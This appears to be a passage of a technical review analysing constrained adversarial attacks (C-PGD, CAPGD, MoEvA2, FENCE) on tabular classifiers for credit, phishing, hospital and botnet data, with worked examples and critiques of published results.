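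TabPGD, the gradient attack in *CaFA*, rounds values during the attack. It scales each step to the feature's range and rounds whole-number features to the nearest integer, but doesn't round continuous features. For a categorical feature, it adds up the gradients from all iterations and selects the category with the largest total. Small gradients can therefore accumulate until the category changes, as they do in a hidden copy. For TabNet, which represents each category by a list of learned numbers, the attack takes a continuous step in that representation and then selects the closest category.

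The published algorithm does not accumulate small changes to whole-number features from one step to the next. Each step is 1/3,000 of a feature's range, so it reaches half a unit only if the range is at least 1,500. Followed literally, rounding to the nearest integer would leave every whole-number feature with a smaller range at its random starting value. Either the implementation handles this differently, or the attack's success comes mostly from the continuous and categorical features and the random start.

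On a phishing dataset with ten features, *CaFA* reports an attack that satisfied every rule and fooled the model on 77.7% of rows, compared with 3.3% for a tuned PGD attack. The rules were logical statements that an algorithm learned from the data, and *CaFA*'s attack had no access to them. The comparison does not isolate the effect of rounding, because the attacks also differ in their steps and budget, and the paper attributes much of its advantage to the step sizes. *CaFA* also reports a separate attempt to rebuild 11 real phishing pages according to the attacks' outputs. Enforcing feature types made some of the changes possible to implement, for example by giving the address a whole number of characters.

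### Whether to repair or project last

Rounding, repair and projection can each undo what another has just done:

| Last operation | What it guarantees | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Whole numbers | Equalities, inequalities with large coefficients, the budget |
| Repair | Equalities of the form f = ψ | The budget, other rules that involve f |
| Projection | The budget | Whole numbers, non-linear equalities |

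C-PGD applies projection last in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, but in the 2024 restatement it applies repair last, as CAPGD does.

The 36-month loan shows the difference. Suppose the budget is 0.2, the ranges are the same as for the tolerance above, and a step raises the loan to 14,800 dollars and the monthly rate to 1.32%. These are scaled changes of 0.12 and 0.16, which together use up the budget exactly. The row's instalment is still 332.14 dollars, but the formula now requires 519.16.

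With the 2024 order, projection changes nothing, and repair raises the instalment to 519.16. This adds a scaled change of 0.11 and brings the total distance to 0.228. The loan is valid but exceeds the budget, so the final check in the 2024 paper rejects it even if the model misclassifies it.

In the 2022 order, repair comes first and gives the same valid loan at a distance of 0.228. Projection then multiplies all three changes by 0.876, giving a loan of 14,206 dollars at 1.28% with an instalment of 496.00. The formula gives 494.99, so the row is within the budget but breaks the rule by about a dollar. It would pass with a tolerance of 17 dollars but not with a tolerance of one cent. The same projection would turn a whole-number change of 4 into 3.5.

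Repair also tends to use more of the budget than necessary. TabularBench's documentation gives the example of the rule F0 = F1 + F2 and the row (0, 1, 2), which repair changes to (3, 1, 2). Overwriting F0 is simple and exact, but it puts the whole correction on one feature and moves the row by 3. The nearest valid row, (1, 0, 1), is only √3 (about 1.73) away.

According to TabularBench's documentation, its version of CAPGD by default repairs equalities at every iteration and again at the end. The final repair matters because the published pseudocode does not repair the row after the first step, although the attack may return that row. The software also has a "margin for epsilon", with a default of 0.05. If this reserves 5% of the budget for repair, it would not be enough for the loan above, because stopping the same changes at a distance of 0.19 would still leave the repaired row at 0.217.

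A second repair after the 2022 projection would have worked for this loan by lowering the instalment from 496.00 to 494.99, which satisfies the formula and leaves the row at a distance of 0.1997, just inside the budget. It may fail on other loans, because another rule could require a correction in the opposite direction and push the row back outside the budget.

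## The view that the optimiser was at fault

The penalties might work well enough if the attack were better at maximising the loss that contains them. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues tested this by keeping C-PGD's objective, the classification loss minus the unweighted sum of penalties, and replacing the search procedure. The new attack, CAPGD, succeeded on about 50 times as many rows as C-PGD. But C-PGD ran with a step schedule that may have left it almost unable to move, so the comparison probably overstates the value of CAPGD's more elaborate components.

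### Four suspected faults

Simonetto and colleagues suspected four weaknesses in C-PGD's search:

1. The step size shrinks on a fixed schedule. Earlier work on gradient attacks had shown that their success depends heavily on the step size.
2. The attack does not monitor whether the penalised loss is rising, so it cannot react when progress stops.
3. It does not check the constraints between iterations, so it can get locked into a region where every row is invalid.
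4. It starts only from the original row, while other gradient attacks often benefit from a random starting point.

These are conjectures. The paper does not measure how often C-PGD's loss stalled or how many rows got trapped, so the evidence for each fault is how much correcting it improves the attack.

The fourth is the most debatable. In the same group's preliminary experiments for MoEvA2, starting from copies of the original row worked better than starting from random rows. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* attributes this to the original row already satisfying every constraint, which makes it easier to change into another valid row. A random row within the budget violates almost every equality constraint.

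### What CAPGD does differently

CAPGD addresses the first two faults with a single rule for adjusting the step size. It starts with a step of 2ε, twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the penalised loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the last checkpoint.

The attack also uses momentum, so each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move. The momentum setting and the idea of gradually reducing the step size come from a 2020 attack on image classifiers by Croce and Hein. CAPGD runs once from the original row and once from a random row within the budget. It repairs equalities of the form f = ψ during the search.

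CAPGD only partly corrects the third fault. According to the published pseudocode, it returns the row with the highest penalised loss, whether or not that row is valid. Suppose one iteration gives a valid row with a classification loss of 2.0, and the next gives an invalid row with a loss of 2.5 and a penalty of 0.1. The model misclassifies both rows, because with two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, any loss above 0.69 means a wrong prediction. The invalid row has the higher penalised loss, 2.4 against 2.0, so CAPGD keeps it and discards a valid adversarial example.

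### How far ten steps can go

The 2024 paper gives the step size of the original C-PGD as

η(k) = ε × 10^−(1 + ⌊k / ⌊K/M⌋⌋)

Here k is the iteration number, counted from zero, K is the number of iterations, M is 7, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. With 1,000 iterations, ⌊1,000/7⌋ is 142, so the step stays at 0.1ε for 142 iterations before it shrinks tenfold. With ten iterations, ⌊10/7⌋ is 1, so the step shrinks tenfold after every iteration.

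| | 10 iterations (2024) | 1,000 iterations (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of length 0.1ε | 1 | 142 |
| Steps of length 0.01ε | 1 | 142 |
| Steps of length 0.001ε | 1 | 142 |
| Sum of all steps | 0.11ε | 15.8ε |
| Budget ε | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sum in scaled distance | 0.056 | 3.2 |

These sums assume that the attack scales each gradient to length 1. The ten steps of the 2024 run could then cover at most a ninth of the budget. CAPGD's ten steps would add up to about 10.9ε before momentum and projection, nearly 100 times as much, even if it halved its step at every checkpoint.

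A distance of 0.056 is too small to change a whole-number feature whose range is less than 9, even when the attack changes nothing else, because the feature has to move by at least half a unit before it rounds to a new value. A yes/no feature could therefore never flip.

The short schedule also leaves the penalties almost no influence. With ten iterations, C-PGD's first step, which follows only the classification loss, accounts for nine tenths of the total distance. Suppose a rule requires a ≤ b, the original row has a = b, and the first step, of length 0.05, raises a and lowers b equally. The violation is then 0.071. Even if the other nine steps only corrected the violation, they would reduce it by just 0.008, and the row would stay invalid. With 1,000 iterations, the second step is as long as the first and could remove the violation.

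(Repair can move a row further than the gradient steps do, which matters on credit data but not on phishing data, where no rule has the right form.)

### Why the results from 2022, 2023 and 2024 disagree

C-PGD succeeded on 9.85% of loans in 2022, and in 2024 it did not measurably lower the accuracy of any credit model. The schedule is a plausible reason, provided that the code scales each gradient to length 1. The 2023 preprint describes such scaling for C-PGD under the L2 norm, and Simonetto's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, describes it for the plain PGD used to train robust models. But the update formula for C-PGD in the 2024 paper multiplies the step size by the unscaled gradient. If the code follows that formula, the distance covered would depend on the size of the gradients, and the sums in the table would not limit it.

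Published documentation does not settle the matter. The attack reference for TabularBench, the group's own software, has entries for CAPGD, MoEvA2 and their combination, but none for C-PGD. The 2022 paper builds C-PGD on the PGD code in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public library, and does not give a step schedule.

The 2023 results provide an indirect test. With the same number of iterations and budget as in 2024, C-PGD reduced TabTransformer's accuracy on phishing data to 21.8%. In 2024, the group attacked a TabTransformer with the same starting accuracy using CAA, which runs CAPGD first and then MoEvA2 on the rows where CAPGD fails. With a budget of 0.25, CAA reduced accuracy only to 31.5%. Unless the 2023 model was much weaker, an attack confined to a distance of 0.056 could not have done better, so C-PGD must have moved much further than the printed schedule allows with gradients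 of length 1. A change in the schedule or gradient scaling between the two versions would explain why identical settings gave such different results.

The schedule is a weaker explanation for the gap between 2022 and 2024, because the models and the version of the credit data also changed, and either could account for some of the difference. The schedule does fit the direction of the change. In 2022, C-PGD had enough steps to use its whole budget of 0.2, but in 2024 its steps covered at most 0.056, despite a larger budget. The 2022 success rate levelled off only once the budget reached 0.1, so a limit of 0.056 should reduce it.

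The simplest check would be to run C-PGD on the 2024 models for 1,000 iterations. The 2024 paper states that it reuses the settings proposed for each existing attack, but its C-PGD runs use only ten iterations. Another check would be to keep ten iterations and set M to 1, because each step would then stay at 0.1ε and the ten steps would total about ε.

The limited total length of C-PGD's steps cannot explain its original failure. Going from 500 to 2,000 iterations raises that total from 7.9ε to 31.7ε, yet the success rate on credit data rose by less than two percentage points. The optimiser could still have been at fault in 2022 for another reason, since plain PGD was weak at fooling the credit network even without constraints.

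### CAPGD against C-PGD

CAPGD, in 2024, was much stronger than C-PGD. On phishing data, it cut TabTransformer's accuracy to 10.9%, compared with 91.9% under C-PGD. On credit data, it cut RLN's accuracy to 0.2%, while C-PGD left it at 68.3%, the same as with no attack. Other models held up better under CAPGD, including STG, which kept 72.6% accuracy on phishing data and 55.5% on credit data. Neither attack succeeded on botnet data.

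CAPGD succeeded on all 132 original rows that C-PGD solved and on 6,597 more that no other gradient attack in the comparison solved.

The count favours CAPGD in two ways. It combines the results of five random seeds, which gives CAPGD five random starting points per row. C-PGD always starts from the original row, so new seeds should add little. CAPGD also runs from two starting points each time, so it takes 20 steps to C-PGD's ten. These advantages are small compared with a fiftyfold difference, but the step schedule may have a larger effect.

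CAPGD also compares well with MoEvA2. On credit data, VIME's accuracy fell to 2.6% under CAPGD and 24.1% under MoEvA2, and CAPGD finished in about one second instead of 49. MoEvA2 was stronger in other cases. On the same data, it reduced TabTransformer's accuracy to 10.7%, compared with 27.1% under CAPGD. When Simonetto and colleagues compared the two attacks and a third search method, only CAPGD succeeded on 477 rows and only MoEvA2 succeeded on 953. A gradient attack using the summed penalty can therefore rival an evolutionary search on three of the four datasets.

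Running CAPGD for more iterations strengthens the attack only slightly. Simonetto and colleagues varied the number of CAPGD iterations from 5 to 100 within CAA, which combines CAPGD with MoEvA2. On phishing data, TabTransformer's accuracy under attack was 8.9% with ten iterations and 8.3% with 100. The largest further drop beyond ten iterations was for TabNet on WiDS, the hospital dataset, where accuracy fell from 5.3% to 1.6%. More iterations may help CAPGD more when it runs alone, because within CAA, MoEvA2 succeeds on some of the examples where CAPGD fails.

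### Removing one component at a time

To see which changes mattered, Simonetto and colleagues ran four versions of CAPGD, each with one component removed. The table shows how many percentage points of robust accuracy the models regained, averaged across the five architectures. A larger number means the attack relied more on the removed component.

| Component removed | Phishing | Credit | Hospital (WiDS) |
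|---|---|---|---|
| Repair at each iteration | 0.0 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Start from the original row | 2.8 | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| Random start | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Adaptive steps | 13.6 | 4.9 | 16.0 |

Adaptive steps matter most on phishing and hospital data. The largest effect was for TabNet on hospital data, where removing them raised accuracy under attack from 10.2% to 42.3%. This supports the first two suspected faults, but the support for the fourth is weaker. Adding a random start helps, but on credit and hospital data starting from the original row helps more, which agrees with the early experience with MoEvA2. A version with only one start also makes half as many attempts, so some of its loss may come from the fewer attempts rather than the choice of start.

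On credit data, the averages hide large differences between architectures:

| Architecture | Full CAPGD (%) | No repair at each iteration (%) | No adaptive steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 27.1 | 38.3 | 44.4 |
| RLN | 0.2 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| VIME | 2.6 | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| STG | 55.5 | 59.4 | 59.7 |
| TabNet | 6.3 | 30.4 | 7.3 |

Repair during the search matters much more than the step rule for RLN, VIME and TabNet, but the step rule matters more for TabTransformer. The optimiser therefore accounts for part of the difficulty even on credit data.

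The four effects are much too small to explain CAPGD's lead over C-PGD. For RLN on credit data, removing the components one at a time weakens the attack by 5.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 0.9 points, or 8.6 in total, while the gap between the two attacks is 68.1 points. Even the weakest of the four reduced versions, the one without adaptive steps, succeeded on 83% of the rows that either it or the full attack could solve, while C-PGD succeeded on about 2% as many rows as CAPGD.

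Some of this is expected, because components can make up for one another. A random start, for example, may rescue a search with poor steps. But the gap is so wide that something all four versions share probably matters more than any component in the table. They all use momentum and keep the best row instead of the last. Neither would help much if the steps were too short, since momentum could lengthen C-PGD's ten-step path only from 0.11ε to about 0.14ε.

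Longer steps are the more likely cause. Simonetto and colleagues do not state which fixed step replaced the adaptive one, but if it was well above C-PGD's, all four versions had the advantage of longer steps. They also did not test C-PGD with only its steps lengthened, so their experiments can't separate the effect of a badly set schedule from the effect of not having an adaptive one.

### Repair during the search and repair at the end

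The version of CAPGD without repair may still apply repair at the end. Both the 2024 paper and Simonetto's thesis describe it as CAPGD without repair "at each iteration". TabularBench has separate settings for repair at each iteration and repair at the end, so turning off only the first leaves the final repair in place.

Even without repair at each iteration, CAPGD reduced RLN's accuracy on credit data from 68.3% to 5.3%, so most of its outputs satisfied all the rules, including the equalities. Yet Simonetto and colleagues write that optimisation alone does not achieve exact equality, which suggests that either a final repair made these outputs valid or the checker allowed a generous tolerance.

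If the final repair was still applied, the experiment compares early repair with late repair, and the penalties never had to enforce the equalities alone. Removing both repairs could then weaken the attack far more than the table shows.

Late repair can fail because it changes the row after the search has finished. For example, if an attack fools the model by lowering the instalment on the earlier 10,000-dollar loan from 332.14 to 300 dollars and changes nothing else, the final repair restores the original row. Repair at each iteration would have undone this change immediately and left the remaining iterations for changes that survive repair, such as a different loan amount.

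Simonetto and colleagues also changed their description of the repair step between versions of the paper. In a June 2024 preprint, they wrote that it projects each row back into the valid data space. In the final version, they wrote that it repairs only equalities with a single feature on the left and does not guarantee the other relations. The narrower description fits the experiment better, since a true projection onto the valid set should also have changed the results on the phishing and hospital data.

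### Inequalities and computed equalities

On phishing data, removing the repair changed nothing because there was no rule it could enforce. The valid rows that CAPGD found satisfied the relations between features because of the penalties or by chance. Chance played some part, since the phishing rules are easy to satisfy by accident. But in the 2023 experiments of Simonetto and colleagues, the attack on RLN was far more effective on phishing data when it was given the rules. Repair cannot explain that difference, so the penalties must have helped the attack satisfy them.

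The scope of this result depends on what the phishing rules are, which the 2024 paper describes inconsistently. Its main text mentions 14 linear constraints, as does Simonetto's thesis. Its appendix lists seven linear constraints and seven if-then rules, as does *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*. The appendix is more likely to be right, because it gives an example of each type. If so, CAPGD's penalties handled both linear constraints and if-then rules, at least often enough to reduce TabTransformer to 10.9%. The paper does not report how often CAPGD's outputs broke each rule, so the successful rows may rarely have come close to breaking the if-then rules.

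The hospital data is cleaner evidence. All 30 of its relations are linear, and the repair had no noticeable effect, which suggests that few or none are equalities of the form f = ψ. CAPGD reduced accuracy more than MoEvA2 did on all five architectures, and it took 2 to 5 seconds instead of 48 to 77. With a good optimiser, soft penalties can therefore be enough for linear inequalities, at least when there are a few dozen of them.

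For equalities computed from other features, the credit results are evidence against blaming the optimiser. Better steps did not remove the need for repair, and the attack was much stronger when it repaired the row throughout the search. This matches the theory of the absolute-value penalty, which predicts that finite steps will usually miss an exact value but can satisfy an inequality by overshooting its boundary.

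## Why gradient attacks find nothing on botnet data

CAPGD beat C-PGD by a wide margin on phishing, credit and hospital data, but neither attack has succeeded on the botnet dataset, CTU-13. MoEvA2 finds valid adversarial examples for several botnet models using the same penalty functions, so a lack of valid examples cannot explain the failure. The most likely explanation is that a gradient step changes hundreds of features at once, which puts most of the 360 constraints at risk.

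### Which botnet models have valid adversarial examples

Simonetto and colleagues attacked five botnet models with a budget of 0.5. CAPGD never succeeded, and neither did the four versions of it with one component removed. The results of MoEvA2 depend on the model and on the number of generations, which are its rounds of altering and selecting candidate rows. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent:

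| Architecture | No attack | CAPGD | MoEvA2, 50 generations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

(The runs with 50, 200 and 1,000 generations used CAA, the combined attack, but since its CAPGD part contributes nothing here, the successes belong to MoEvA2.)

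TabNet's accuracy also fell to zero at a budget of only 0.25. Every botnet row that TabNet detects therefore has a valid adversarial example within that budget, and CAPGD found none of them.

STG's accuracy, by contrast, did not change even with a budget of 5. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports that CAA lowered the accuracy of twelve STG models, trained on botnet data in different ways, by at most 0.3 percentage points. STG learns which features to use, so it may rely mostly on features that the attacker cannot change. TabTransformer's accuracy fell to 86.5% with a budget of 5 but barely changed with smaller budgets. No other attack did much better than CAPGD against these two models, so its failure there is weak evidence about gradients, and the informative cases are TabNet, VIME and RLN.

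In the 2022 experiments in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, MoEvA2 succeeded on 12.92% of the botnet rows after 100 generations, 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000. Budgets from 0.5 to 8 gave similar results. Fooling the network took the search longer than satisfying the rules. In a trial run with 100 generations, the network's predicted botnet probability was falling slowly but had not reached the decision threshold.

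MoEvA2's success also depends heavily on the classifier. Against a random forest trained on the same data, it succeeded on only 5.41% of the rows, or 7.62% if invalid rows count as successes. Retraining the neural network on MoEvA2's adversarial examples reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.8%. The 360 rules were the same in all three cases.

### The same penalty without its gradient

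One of MoEvA2's three objectives is the same sum of penalties that C-PGD subtracts from its loss. MoEvA2 accepts a row only when this sum is zero, and for each of the 389 botnet rows it found a version that met this condition and was misclassified.

The penalty therefore works as a measure of violation. It is zero for rows that satisfy the constraints, and a search that ranks rows by it can find valid adversarial examples. Gradient attacks fail because they follow the gradient of the penalty jointly with the gradient of the loss.

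This is the strongest inference the botnet data allows, but MoEvA2 and C-PGD differ in four ways besides their use of gradients, and these differences could explain some of MoEvA2's success.

MoEvA2 keeps its objectives separate. Suppose one candidate row is valid and has a botnet probability of 90%, while another has a probability of 20% and a total violation of 3. Under C-PGD's objective, the valid row scores 0.11 and the invalid one scores 1.61 − 3 = −1.39, so the penalty outweighs the invalid row's progress towards misclassification. MoEvA2 can keep both rows because neither is better on both objectives. Its ranking also compares violations only with other violations, so the units of a penalty, such as bytes or packets, matter much less.

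MoEvA2 never has to leave the valid set, because its population begins as copies of the original row and it can discard a bad candidate and continue from a valid one. C-PGD also starts from the original row, but it has only one current row, so once a step breaks some rules, it must return to the valid set from there. The penalty in MoEvA2 might then serve mainly to reject invalid rows, and its size might hardly matter. Replacing the summed penalty with a yes-or-no check would show whether the size helps.

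Two-point crossover recombines values that already fit together. It builds a new row by copying one stretch of features from one parent and the rest from another. If the features of a port are next to each other, a child can inherit them all from the same parent, which preserves the relations among them.

MoEvA2 also examines far more rows than CAPGD. With 100 generations and 100 new candidates in each, it evaluates about 10,000 rows for every original, whereas CAPGD takes 20 gradient steps. Against VIME, MoEvA2 took 107 seconds and CAPGD took 4. Simonetto and colleagues increased CAPGD to 100 iterations without any effect on botnet data, and C-PGD had already failed with 2,000. The gradient attacks therefore probably didn't fail just because they took too few steps, but the RLN results are a reason for caution. MoEvA2 had lowered RLN's accuracy by less than four points after 100 generations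 and by more than 70 after 200, so an attack can show almost no progress shortly before it succeeds.

One published comparison tests whether the penalty matters to the search at all. In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto and colleagues also attacked each model without using the rules, and counted any invalid output as a failure:

| Architecture | No attack | Attack using the rules | Attack ignoring the rules |
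|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 96.1 | 0.0 | 96.1 |
| VIME | 95.1 | 40.8 | 95.1 |
| RLN | 97.8 | 94.0 | 97.8 |

Without the rules, the attack found nothing, so a valid starting row, crossover and thousands of candidates are not enough, and the penalty contributes to MoEvA2's success. The comparison doesn't show whether the penalty guides the search or filters out invalid candidates, because an attack that ignores the rules can do neither.

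### Small risks multiplied 360 times

The more rules a dataset has, the more reliably each of them has to hold. If every rule held 99% of the time, independently of the others, the share of valid rows would be 0.99 raised to the number of rules:

| Dataset | Rules | Valid rows if each rule holds 99% of the time | Rate per rule needed for half the rows to be valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 14 | 87% | 95.2% |
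| Hospital | 30 | 74% | 97.7% |
| Botnet | 360 | 2.7% | 99.81% |

An attack that handles each rule equally well on every dataset would therefore look successful on phishing data and hopeless on botnet data, even without conflicting gradients or false minima.

At a rate of 2.7%, C-PGD would have produced about ten valid rows out of 389 in 2022, but it produced none. Zero valid rows out of 389 suggests a true rate below about 0.8%, which would mean each rule held at most 98.7% of the time if the rules failed independently. The rules probably failed more often than that, because violations tend to occur together in the same rows, which leaves more rows fully valid than independence would predict.

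For CAPGD, the calculation is harder to apply, because the 2024 paper reports only robust accuracy.

MoEvA2 largely escapes the multiplication because it builds up its changes over many generations. If a change affected only 20 rules, and each held with 99% probability, about 82% of such changes would leave the row valid, and the search could discard the others before making the next change. A gradient attack makes all its changes together, so it can't discard invalid ones along the way.

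### A starting row on the edge of many rules

The way the features were built makes dense changes especially risky. In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) created the 756 features by grouping traffic by port, the number that identifies a network service. They used 17 common ports and one extra category for all other traffic. For each port, the features include the total, minimum and maximum number of packets, bytes and seconds per connection, computed over one minute.

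The totals are consistent with 18 groups of 42 features each, including 24 per group that the attacker can change. If the 360 rules are spread evenly, each group has 20 rules.

The original row is exactly at the limit of many of these rules. For example, the attacker cannot reduce the number of connections below its original value, so any step that lowers it breaks a rule. If the loss gradient pointed up or down at random for one connection count in each of 18 groups, the first step would have a 1 in 262,144 chance of satisfying all 18 rules.

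Ports without traffic are also at the edge of what the constraints allow. Their packet and byte counts are both zero, and a packet can carry at most 1,500 bytes. If a gradient step raises the byte count but not the packet count, the row becomes invalid. To stay valid, the attack has to raise several features together in the right proportions.

Rounding can erase the change to one feature but not to another that should change with it. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over 432 features moves each by 0.024 of its range. For a whole-number feature with a range below 21, this is less than half a unit, so rounding cancels it. A byte count with a range of one million would move by 24,000. The attack could then add thousands of bytes to a port while rounding leaves its connection count unchanged. A sparse change of the same length would move fewer features, each by a larger amount, so more of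 the changes would remain after rounding.

The units of the penalties may cause another problem. Because CAPGD keeps the row with the highest penalised loss, it can keep the original, which has no penalty. Suppose another row has a classification loss of 10, which means the network gives the correct label a probability of only 0.005%. If the software measures penalties in bytes, exceeding one packet-size limit by 11 bytes is enough to make the original score higher. CAPGD would then return the original, and the model's accuracy would stay the same, as it did for all five architectures. This is a conjecture, but counting the outputs that equal their originals would be an easy check.

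### Opposed gradients and totals across ports

The 2022 paper's explanation is that the 360 penalty terms have opposing gradients. The grouping of rules by port makes this less likely as a general explanation. Except for rules that involve totals across ports, rules about different ports share no features, so their gradients are perpendicular. Serious conflict would be limited to rules within the same group.

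Even when the penalty gradients are perpendicular to the loss gradient, they can take up most of each step, because all the terms share it. This is consistent with the sharp fall in misclassification when C-PGD added penalties to PGD. The problem is the balance between the loss and the penalties, so larger penalty weights would make it worse.

Rules that tie totals across ports would be harder to satisfy, because adding traffic on one port would require a matching change elsewhere. The papers' example rules, the packet-size limit and the ban on removing connections, don't have this form. Another search attack, BF\*, provides indirect evidence. It searches a graph of possible changes and does not support relations between features, but Simonetto and colleagues found that it lowered TabNet's accuracy on botnet data from 96.1% to 13.0%.

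BF\* does not enforce the relations, so most of the rows that TabNet detects must have adversarial examples that satisfy them by chance. This would be very unlikely if equalities between totals covered all the changeable features. The result is easier to explain if BF\* changes few features and therefore affects few relations. This evidence comes mainly from TabNet, because BF\* almost never succeeded on the other four models.

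### A gradient attack that changes one port at a time

Chernikova and Oprea had already attacked a neural network on these 756 features three years before C-PGD, and their attack uses gradients. It has no penalties. Instead, it changes related features together so that the row stays valid throughout:

1. The attack computes the gradient of the network's botnet score and selects the changeable feature with the largest entry.
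2. It identifies the port to which this feature belongs and adds a fixed number of connections there. The gradient determines whether they use TCP, UDP or both, which are the two main protocols for sending packets.
3. It changes the number of packets sent, which represents the whole group, according to the gradient.
4. It adjusts the total bytes and duration in the direction of their own gradients, but keeps them within the range that the number of packets allows.
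5. It recalculates the smallest and largest values per connection.
6. If the row is now too far from the original, it halves the change in packets and tries again.

The attack succeeded on 99% of the rows at an L2 distance of 16. In one example, at a distance of 14, it added 12 TCP connections on port 443, with 87 packets of 1,292 bytes each, below the 1,500-byte limit. At distances above 10, no successful attack needed more than 12 new connections. The attack changed at most three ports on average, and only one at distances above 12.

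This result depended on the gradient. Chernikova and Oprea also tested one version that selected features at random and another that also randomized the size of the changes. Both performed poorly on the 756 features. On individual connection records, where the attacker can change only three features, the fully random version reached 73% at a distance of 2, compared with 100% for the full attack. The classifiers also differ, but random changes seem much less effective when the data has hundreds of aggregated features.

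So the loss gradient contains useful information about botnet traffic. CAPGD's results apply only to gradient attacks that rely on penalties and change all features together, although Simonetto and colleagues conclude from them that gradient attacks are ineffective on this dataset.

FENCE's results are not directly comparable with CAPGD's. Its distances must be on a different scale. If every feature ran from 0 to 1, changing all 42 features of one port could move a row by at most √42, or about 6.5, yet the example with one changed port is at a distance of 14. A budget of 16 may therefore be generous. The network is also different, and the attack guarantees validity only under its own rules, which predate the list of 360 rules. FENCE also depends on update procedures written for network traffic, while C-PGD and MoEvA2 need only a list of rules.

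### Experiments that would separate the causes

FENCE differs from C-PGD in two ways at once: it changes few ports, and it enforces the relations exactly. An attack that used penalties but could change only one port would show which difference matters more. Several other experiments would also help:

| Experiment | Informative result |
|---|---|
| Record how often each rule holds in the outputs | Rates near 98% for every rule would point to multiplication, and rates near zero for a few would point to those rules |
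| Add the rules of one port at a time | A steady decline would point to multiplication, and a sudden drop to a particular rule |
| Run the attack and the checker without rounding | Many new successes would point to whole-number features |
| Measure the angles between gradients at each step | Strongly negative cosines from the second step on would support the idea of opposed gradients |
| Divide each penalty by its typical size | Many new successes would point to units and weights |

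In their 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues listed how often each rule held for credit data, but the 2022 and 2024 papers do not give this breakdown for botnet data. Their tests of CAPGD's components do not include a version without rounding.

The closest experiment to adding rules is the defence in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* that gives the model new binary features computed from pairs of existing ones. By the paper's formula, the botnet data probably gained 171 such features, each with its own rule, and the credit data ten. MoEvA2's success rate fell from 100% to zero on botnet data, but by only 17 percentage points on credit data. A large number of extra rules can therefore defeat even a search that uses no gradients, as multiplication of risk would predict. But the defence added all the rules at once and retrained the network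 on the new features, so the network itself may have become harder to fool. The new features also switch abruptly, so the penalties don't measure how close a row is to a switch.

The malware data in *Tabular Bench* suggests that the number of relations alone is a poor guide to how hard a dataset is to attack. It has only seven relations, but 24,222 features, most of which appear in every relation. CAA lowered the accuracy of the five malware models by at most two percentage points. Simonetto and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the number of features and to how many of them each relation involves. Because MoEvA2 is part of CAA and also failed, these models may have few valid adversarial examples within the budget.

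## Whether exact enforcement keeps the attack working

A solver can return a row that satisfies every rule exactly, which penalties often fail to do, but that row may no longer fool the model. How effective the attack remains depends mainly on when the solver enforces the rules and how many features it changes.

### PGD followed by a solver

Before introducing C-PGD, *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* tried the most direct form of exact enforcement. PGD first changed the row without applying the rules. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, then searched for a row close to PGD's output that satisfied every rule and stayed within the budget.

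| Dataset | Attack | Valid (%) | Misclassified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | PGD | 0.00 | 22.20 |
| Credit | PGD + solver | 2.43 | 0.00 |
| Botnet | PGD | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| Botnet | PGD + solver | 100.00 | 0.00 |

On botnet data, the solver made every row valid, but the model no longer misclassified any of them. Valid adversarial examples existed, since MoEvA2 found some, but the solver's objective did not include misclassification.

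The credit result is a different failure. The solver returned a valid row for only about 97 of the 4,000 loans. The paper's explanation is that the solver could not find an optimal solution within the budget, but a solution always existed, because the original loan is within the budget and satisfies the rules to within a fraction of a cent in the instalment. The solver probably failed because most of the credit rules are non-linear, and solvers handle non-linear rules much less reliably than linear ones.

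### Why the nearest valid row can fail

Suppose a row has two features, a and b, and the only rule is a = b. The model's score for the wrong class is 2a − b, and the row starts at (0.5, 0.5). The model misclassifies it once the score has risen by 0.10. With an L2 budget of 0.2, three rows are of interest:

| Row | a | b | Rise in score | Valid | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD's output | 0.679 | 0.411 | 0.447 | No | Yes |
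| Nearest valid row to it | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.045 | Yes | No |
| Best valid row within the budget | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.141 | Yes | Yes |

PGD gains most of its score by moving a and b apart, which the rule forbids. Replacing its output with the nearest valid row removes exactly that part of the change.

For a flat valid set and a linear score, this has a simple formula. Let g be the gradient of the score and θ the angle between g and the valid set. The three rises are then

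ε‖g‖, ε‖g‖ cos²θ and ε‖g‖ cos θ

In the example, cos θ is 0.316, so the nearest valid row keeps 10% of PGD's gain, while the best valid row keeps 32%. The nearest valid row does worse because it is only 0.063 from the original, which leaves two thirds of the budget unused.

An attack that returns the row to the valid set after every step avoids this waste. Each step loses its invalid part, but the next step starts from the resulting valid row, so the row can keep moving along the valid set until it reaches the edge of the budget.

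How much of the gradient the projection removes depends on the gradient's direction as well as the number of equalities. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, the average of cos²θ would be the dimension of the valid surface divided by the number of features. For 28 credit features and five independent equalities, that is 23/28, or 82%, so the loss would be small. But real loans all lie on the valid surface, so training does little to control how steep the network is in directions that leave it. The gradient may therefore point away from the surface much more than a random direction would.

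### Exact repair at every step

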